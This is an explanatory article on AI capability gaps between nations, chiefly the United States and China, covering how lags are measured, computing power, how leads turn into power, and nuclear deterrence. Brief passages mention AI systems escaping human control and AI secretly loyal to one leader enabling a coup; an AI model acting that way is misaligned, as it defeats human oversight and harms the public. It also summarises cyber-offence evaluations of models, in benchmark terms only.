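# Forecasting the Harm from AI Gaps Between Nations

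## What is an AI gap between nations, and what harm could it do?

An AI gap between nations is a difference between countries in the artificial intelligence they can build, run, use or access. Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China. The state with the stronger AI is the leader, its closest rival is the follower, and any state outside that rivalry is a third country. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has.

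Governments care about the gap because they expect AI to take over much of the work that now needs educated people. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers still argue over what would count as AGI. They agree even less about how a lead in such systems would affect other countries, and their forecasts range from a commercial handicap to the loss of independence.

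### Four kinds of gap

A country can be strong in one part of AI and weak in another. When people discuss an AI gap, they usually mean a gap in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a few countries produce such models, though many groups are not far behind. The paper comes from the developer OpenAI and draws on interviews with senior national security figures. Negele and colleagues estimate that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025.

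Nations also differ in computing power. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a model, and its users need more chips to run it. Negele and colleagues put Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at about 5 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, so a nation's power will depend on both how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. On that view, two countries with the same model would still be unequal if one could run a million copies and the other ten thousand. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that nobody yet tracks routinely. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a political decision to put computing to national use and the capacity coming online.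 A country with many scattered private data centres might score well on the first measure and badly on the second, which would hurt it in a crisis.

Nations also differ in how widely AI is used across the economy and the state. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), the United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 70.1 per cent of its working-age population using AI. The United States, home of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranks 21st with 31.3 per cent. The figure is 27.5 per cent for the Global North and 15.4 per cent for the Global South, and the gap is growing. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI at all, according to an earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. These figures count people, so they are poor evidence of whether an army or a tax office has changed how it works. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues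 interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He thinks this kind of absorption matters more than the technology itself.

The last gap is in access to models that other countries build, and it can open suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported that the company complied by switching both models off for every customer. Earlier American limits had covered chips and supercomputers but had not restricted models on this scale. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again.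 It kept the licence requirement for companies that were not on its list. Foreign users lost access even though their own countries' laboratories were as capable as before. A country that scores well on AI use, like the Emirates, may still depend on another government's decisions for access.

### The harms and who bears them

A leader confident in its new weapons might start a war. Either side might also launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. The follower might want to stop the leader from pulling away, or the leader might want to stop the follower from catching up. Negele and colleagues describe hostile moves ranging from export controls through cyberattacks on data centres to preventive war, which they note has been rare. Hendrycks and colleagues recall, however, that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.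 The leader and the follower would bear the first losses, but fighting could easily reach others, most obviously Taiwan, where much of the world's AI chip production takes place.

A state with a large enough advantage can get concessions by threat, without fighting, and how much it can get depends partly on nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue adversaries but could still suffer nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer needs to fear even that. A follower with a surviving nuclear arsenal keeps a last line of defence only in the first case. Most third countries have no nuclear weapons, so they lack that defence in both cases.

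Cyberattacks could harm almost anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which an AI-enabled weapon suddenly and comprehensively destroys a state's critical infrastructure. A more immediate concern, according to experts cited by Reuters, is banks, which run on complex, interconnected and often decades-old systems. The same model that finds vulnerabilities can also help defenders fix them, so the gap in access also does harm by leaving some defenders without that help. When Washington restored access to Mythos 5, it chose American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and their counterparts abroad went without.

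Lasting economic subordination is slower and involves no single event. Negele and colleagues picture a world of "AGI-makers" and "AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets the systems that drive growth, and on what terms. The takers might well grow richer in absolute terms, but they would lose bargaining power, perhaps permanently. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a scenario in which middle AI powers never catch up. Some analysts use the term "decisive economic advantage" for the extreme form, in which economic feedback keeps widening the lead. Both follower and third countries could end up in the subordinate position.

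The people of the leading country could suffer too, and a ranking of nations does not measure that harm. The officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Negele and colleagues add the possibility of a coup. Ordinary coups need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. AI systems could be loyal to one leader, even secretly, which would let a small group of officials or company heads get around the usual checks on their power. The case for this danger is mostly theoretical so far.

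Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction altogether, could happen even without a gap between nations. It is relevant here because a close contest may tempt developers to cut their testing short.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes the term as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking about a single AI project, which might belong to a company. For states, the term means a lead large enough for one state to dominate all the others.

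The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high, and it changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A war that killed a hundred million people and left no victor would not meet the definition, so anyone who looks only at the chance of such an advantage will miss a good part of the possible harm.

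People in the field disagree most deeply about whether AI could give a state such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one side the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. They then expect AI to produce weapons that let the leader disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner takes this position in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, writing that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

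Others expect the lead to erode, as other technological leads have, through diffusion, the spread of a capability by imitation, purchase, publication or theft. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or coalition. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. A large country would need a much smaller jump. If it already produced a quarter of the world's output, it would match all other countries combined by tripling its output while theirs stayed the same. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger accepts that AGI would probably bring its owner military advantages,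 but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate.

### Whether harm occurs, and how large it is

A forecast of whether harm will occur needs a clearly defined event and a date. For example, a single probability can answer whether a state will use AI to cut off power to a million people in another country before 2035. Forecasting the size of the harm is much harder because it requires spreading probability over every possible amount of damage, including none. Suppose two forecasters both see a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, but one has in mind a crisis that kills 1,000 people and the other a war that kills 100 million. They would give the same answer in a survey that covered only the probability of harm, even though the expected toll is 100 deaths for the first and 10 million for the second.

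Much of the difficulty in estimating the harm comes from its heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. A small disagreement about the rarest cases can therefore outweigh everything else in the estimate. Some of the harms also lack a common unit. Economists can at least try to estimate the financial cost of a bank closure, but nobody has a good way of adding decades of dictatorship to a count of deaths.

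The probabilities themselves can also be in doubt. An insurer who covers houses against fire faces ordinary risk, because it does not know which house will burn but has long records and a model that its competitors would also accept. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. For example, Negele and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years with predictions of growth well above 10 per cent a year over the same period. Ten years at 10 per cent would leave an economy more than twice as large as ten years at an ordinary 2 per cent, so the gain from AI would be roughly 70 to 100 times Acemoglu's. Averaging the two predictions would describe an outcome that neither camp expects, because one sees AI as a fairly normal technology that firms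 take up slowly and the other thinks it can stand in for workers without limit.

People with long experience of security policy are no better placed to predict this future. None of those Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could. The sample is modest and comes from a company with a stake in the subject, but the interviewees' lack of confidence is consistent with the spread of the published estimates.

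### Five links between a lead and its harm

The size of the harm depends on how large the lead is, whether it lasts, whether it turns into power, how the leader and its rivals act, and how much damage follows. These factors would all matter if, for example, one country's AI were better than any other's at finding flaws in software.

The leading nation's AI may find a few more flaws than its rival's, or a whole class of flaws that the rival's AI cannot find. The lead may last two years, or it may end in two months because someone steals the model or publishes an equivalent.

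The next step is conversion, which means turning AI capability into military, economic or political power. For a list of flaws to be useful as a weapon, someone has to turn it into attacks that work on systems the other side has not yet repaired. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues more generally that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would need to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

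The fourth link is what each country chooses to do. The leader might warn the world and help repair the flaws, or keep them secret for later use. The rival might work harder, negotiate, or bomb the data centre. Timing also matters. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the risks are greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when neither side can be sure what the other has. The last link is the damage itself. An attack on a power grid could leave one city without power for an evening, or a whole country without heating for a month in winter.

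If each of these five links were uncertain by a factor of three, multiplying them would give an estimate of harm that was uncertain by a factor of 243. The links also affect one another, which simple multiplication ignores. A leading nation that expects its lead to be short may hurry to use it. A frightened rival may start a war over a capability that would never have worked, causing enormous damage even though the third link, conversion, had failed completely.

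## How large are the gaps today, and how well can they be measured?

On most recent general comparisons, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by about six or seven months. Estimates from other tests range from two to eight months. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power, perhaps sixteenfold, but it does not lead on some other measures.

To express a gap in months, evaluators usually give models from both countries the same tests. They then look for the American model that scored about as well as the newest Chinese one and count the time between the two release dates. The result depends on which tests they choose and which models they can access.

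### The lag between American and Chinese models

The research organisation Epoch AI makes one of the broadest comparisons, combining benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month figure comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

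These averages have considerable measurement error. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models at the end of 2025, at 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the interval spans about five months of progress, not much less than the lag itself.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models using a method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model (the student) and a difficulty δ for each task (the exam question). The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that gives 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100 per cent as ability increases. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber, software engineering, natural sciences,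 abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The next Chinese model that CAISI tested, GLM-5.2, came closer to American models. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in cyber.

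The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did as well as Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The often-quoted gap of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it warns against applying either result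 outside cyber.

Figures from the last months of 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also cited Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and suggested that tighter controls could lengthen the lag to nine months.

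In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cyber. An American developer had found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is within the range UK AISI had already published, so the finding is less of a change than the committees suggest. The finding matters more because, if the developer is right, an open-weight model has repeated one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. The institute had warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would do so.

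### Why the estimates disagree

Results for a single model can be very far apart. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within hours took first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* called it the first Chinese model to do so. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

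A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a much less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The tests were preliminary and few, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Estimates of how far behind China is could reasonably differ depending on whether they measure coding or cyberattack ability.

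The shortest estimates tend to come from developers. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing any results and kept some of them secret. Secrecy matters because the answers to public tests can end up in training data. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's secret test in the same field, they scored 42 and 78. PortBench is also harder, so the wider gap does not prove that anyone trained on the public test. CAISI is not neutral either, since it is part of the US government, but its cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with UK AISI's, and both picked the same model as the closest match.

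Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6 per cent for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and 99.5 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference of less than one problem. On another set, GLM-5.2 scored higher. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for these tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than the one between the two models.

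Headlines about a vanishing gap often rest on differences in test scores, which don't measure the gap in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that the top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind the top American ones on LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 and 47 for the leading American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap of 28 per cent. New American models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, but most of the difference between the two gaps probably comes from the choice of test.

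The Next Web (2026) reported a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from their Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. A percentage difference between such ratings is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how the models compare. On the usual reading of such scales, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

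A lag measured in months can also mislead, because the frontier moves in jumps. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, though, 8 points should take about seven months. Both figures can be right. Suppose the leader released a much better model yesterday, and a follower has matched the model that led the world until then. Epoch's method for comparing countries would put the lag at one day, however large the jump.

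Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes the figures even harder to interpret. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power would amount to a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. That estimate is second-hand and depends on how the institute modelled the effect of computing power. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse in cyber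 than in other areas. If so, a follower would look closest to the leader on the tasks that are easiest to copy, and an index made up mostly of those tasks would understate how far it lags on the rest.

Finally, evaluators can test only the models they can access. On the Chrome test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and GPT-5.5, the better of two publicly released American models, a score of 41. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release, scored 57. Including it nearly doubles the gap. Chinese companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the two governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so their true position is rarely visible until a release like DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 reveals it. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly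 considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, which would leave foreign evaluators with much less to test.

### Computing power and use

The gap in computing power is larger than the gap in models, and estimates of it vary just as much. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that implies a smaller ratio for spending, about 7.5, with five large American companies spending $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and four Chinese companies spending $102 billion. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, but that figure excludes the Chinese state's investment funds.

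Computing power is also hard to assign to a country. Chinese developers have long rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a count of the chips inside China misses some of what they use. Washington has recently moved to restrict this practice. Measures of raw arithmetic speed also leave out factors such as memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index from November 2026 that is meant to include them.

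China's strengths do not easily make up for a shortage of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use to an AI developer without advanced chips and memory. Qian makes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, along with a similar one about talent. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Even so, the United States has sixteen times as much computing power but a lead of only about six months in AI capability, so the gap in computing power is a poor guide to the gap in capability.

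Wide use of a country's models is different from wide use within that country. The House committees found Chinese open-weight models in use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to trace. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because the Chinese companies give away their best models.

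A country with no frontier developer can rent a closed American model and have almost no lag until somebody cuts it off, or it can download an open-weight model, which has lately meant a lag of about four months. On these figures, a government with no AI industry could be as close to the frontier as European developers, who were 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025. Running the model need not cost much. When UK AISI set models to attack its simulated company network, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a country that wants to run millions of copies needs its own chips or access to someone else's.

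The ranking of countries therefore changes with the measure:

| Measure | In the lead | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability of the best models | United States | about 6.5 months over China | 80,000 Hours |
| Best open-weight model, June 2026 | China | not stated in months | CAISI |
| AI computing power | United States | about 16 times China's | 80,000 Hours |
| Capital spending by the largest companies, 2026 | United States | about 7.5 times China's | Heffernan |
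| Electricity generation | China | about twice the American total | Qian |
| Share of working-age people who use AI | United Arab Emirates | 70.1 per cent, against 31.3 in the United States | Microsoft |

### What a six-month lag is worth

The capability gap between a follower and the frontier depends on both how many months the follower lags and how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. A country that stayed seven months behind throughout would have seen its gap in points almost double.

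The research group METR offers a more concrete scale. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Suppose the horizon doubles every D days and the follower moves along the same curve L days later. The leader's horizon is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. For a lag of six months, three common estimates of D give these results:

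| Doubling time | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 5.7 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 3.9 hours |

The slowest rate is close to METR's long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The fastest, a doubling every 89 days, comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and covers only models released since 2024. METR later corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. The middle rate comes from mid-2026 estimates. UK AISI found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic gives roughly four months.

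Nobody can settle the question with the newest models, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and Mythos Preview has already reached that limit. Uncertainty about the lag widens the range further. A four-month lag at the slowest rate gives a ratio of 1.5, and an eight-month lag at the fastest gives nearly 7.

These numbers don't measure relative power. A horizon four times as long does not make a country's AI four times as useful, let alone the country four times as strong, and it ignores how many copies the country can run. Even within one test, the ratio depends on what the evaluator counts. In the simulated attack on a company network, the best American models got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in the institutes' earlier tests did so in six and seven out of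 ten. The gap was therefore six- or sevenfold for an attacker who gains nothing until the last step.

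## When does an AI lead become power over other states?

An AI lead becomes power over another state when it changes what that state's government does or can do. A better score on a simulated network attack does not do that. Somebody has to find a task that the model can perform and that matters to another government, do it at a price worth paying, and get an army, a ministry or a company to rely on the result. Even then, the other government may refuse to give way. A lead can fail to become power at any of these steps. Refusal matters most for the worst outcomes, because a state with nuclear weapons can back its refusal with a nuclear threat.

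### From a capable model to influence

According to CNAS, an AI lead becomes power over other states only if AI is more cost-effective than other ways of doing the same job. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, illustrates how large AI's cost advantage could become. Half a dozen mathematicians looking for new ways to break codes might cost a million dollars for each promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At roughly 30 cents an attempt, the agents would be better value even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed.

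An AI lead will probably produce power sooner in fields like cyber and mathematics, where answers are quick to check, than in fields where somebody has to build and test hardware. A computer can test a code-breaking method in minutes, but a new submarine sensor needs trials at sea.

Danzig worries mainly about adoption, and the country with the best models may not be the quickest to use them. In November 2025, Generous and his co-authors found that the American defence establishment had little ability to apply the most powerful models to its most important work, because it lacked the computing infrastructure and bought things too slowly. They thought Chinese companies were already working closely with the People's Liberation Army, though they gave this only a sentence. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that governments also depend on private laboratories, which hold most of the capability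 and most of the knowledge of its weaknesses.

How much influence a leader gains also depends on the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula from security planning, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. A leader that can break into old banking software has power over a country whose banks still run it, but little over one that has replaced it.

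CNAS describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Growth would work slowly but could pay for everything else, and RAND's idea of a decisive economic advantage depends on it. New weapons could work much faster. The last two mechanisms could easily weaken the leader, for example if its AI systems escaped control or made its society less cohesive. CNAS calls its analysis "informed speculation", so the list is better read as a set of possibilities than as a forecast.

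### How far AI could speed up military science

Pruet and colleagues interviewed some of Washington's most senior former security officials, including a former national security adviser and two former deputies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". To address this confusion, the paper lists twelve technical questions that AI developers could help answer.

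| Area | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When and how will AI speed up militarily important science? How far will it lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological threats? What would let it surpass people at strategy and negotiation? |
| National resources | Will computing power decide national power? How much will the capacity to run models shape growth and military advantage? How much computing and research do the key thresholds require? How will costs change? |
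| Understanding rivals | Can AI work out secrets from unprotected information? How well can it turn many sources, some of them deceptive, into useful options? How far will it shorten decisions? Can a data centre make major discoveries that outsiders cannot see? How well can AI predict and shape behaviour? |

Some of these questions are already practical. The authors ask, for instance, whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. If the United States really has sixteen times China's computing power, it has already passed that ratio. Nobody has yet shown that its science is advancing faster than China's as a result.

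Their main example is submarines. Suppose AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress and reached the point otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service until late this century. Before the last of the twelve boats first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what the designers expected by the time the class retired.

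The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At ten times the normal pace, science would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035. At twice the normal pace, it would get there in 2055, which would give the navy another twenty years to respond.

Nobody knows which speed is closer to the truth. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, also a factor of ten. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if good predictions kept researchers attached to bad theories. There are some precedents for a large jump. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. But protein researchers had a large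 public collection of solved structures to train on, and they could measure success exactly. Submarine detection researchers have much less public data, and they can't measure success nearly as precisely.

After a discovery, somebody would still have to build the sensors, spread them over an ocean and keep them working. As of late 2025, Generous and his co-authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a country would try to keep such a breakthrough secret.

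### What a leader would need to disarm a nuclear rival

Submarines matter because they protect a state's second-strike capability, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed AI's effect on this capability in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will take more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital. A country leading in AI would face the same limit if nuclear deterrence survives.

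Lalwani described three ways a state leading in AI could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches, or combine these. Destroying the arsenal means finding submarines in the open ocean and, in Russia and China, truck-mounted missile launchers that move around and hide in tunnels and under bridges.

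*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds further requirements. The leader would have to destroy hardened silos, which takes an almost direct hit on each one. It would also have to prevent launch on warning, in which a state fires as soon as its sensors report an attack. And its rulers would have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945.

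Partial success is not enough because a few surviving weapons can do enormous damage. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike pays:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a cost that the attacker pays in either case. To see how the formula behaves, suppose that the rival has 100 launchers, that the attack on each succeeds or fails independently, and that a single survivor is enough to inflict the full damage D. If I is small enough to ignore, the results are:

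| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Prize needed for the strike to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | about 38,000 times D |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 times D |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 times D |

A leading state that can destroy 90 per cent of the launchers has no sane reason to attack. If it can destroy 99.9 per cent, it would probably succeed, but with a one-in-ten risk of losing its cities. The example exaggerates how sharply the outcome changes, since one surviving launcher would do less damage than ten. Missile defences would also help the attacker by shooting down some of the surviving missiles. But failures may not be independent. If one decoy fools the sensors, a hundred may too.

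A leading state would also struggle to know which row of the table applied to it, because it cannot rehearse the attack and ordinary exercises would hardly distinguish 99 per cent from 99.9. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed complete certainty about the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who attacked on the basis of that claim would be risking the country.

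### Whether AI could supply it

Pimpale argues, mainly on grounds of cost, that an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence. In his view, deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival was too expensive, though nothing that disarming one requires is physically impossible. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks would cut the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

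The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two weapons equally expensive. That would favour the side with more money but would not make missile defence cheap.

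Even a tenfold fall in costs looks hard to reach on Pimpale's own evidence. In the accounts he examines, from Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration take another 21 or 22. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the cost of making the rockets would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects savings there even without better robots, since manufacturing includes a lot of office work and many components are expensive because companies make so few of them. His prediction is possible, but it requires AI to transform manufacturing as well as design.

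Winter-Levy doubts that money is the only obstacle to finding submarines. The ocean is vast, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but a rival would respond by jamming the sensors, planting decoys or keeping its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

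The Cold War offers a partial test. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The United States still did not attack. Tracking submarines was of limited use while the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

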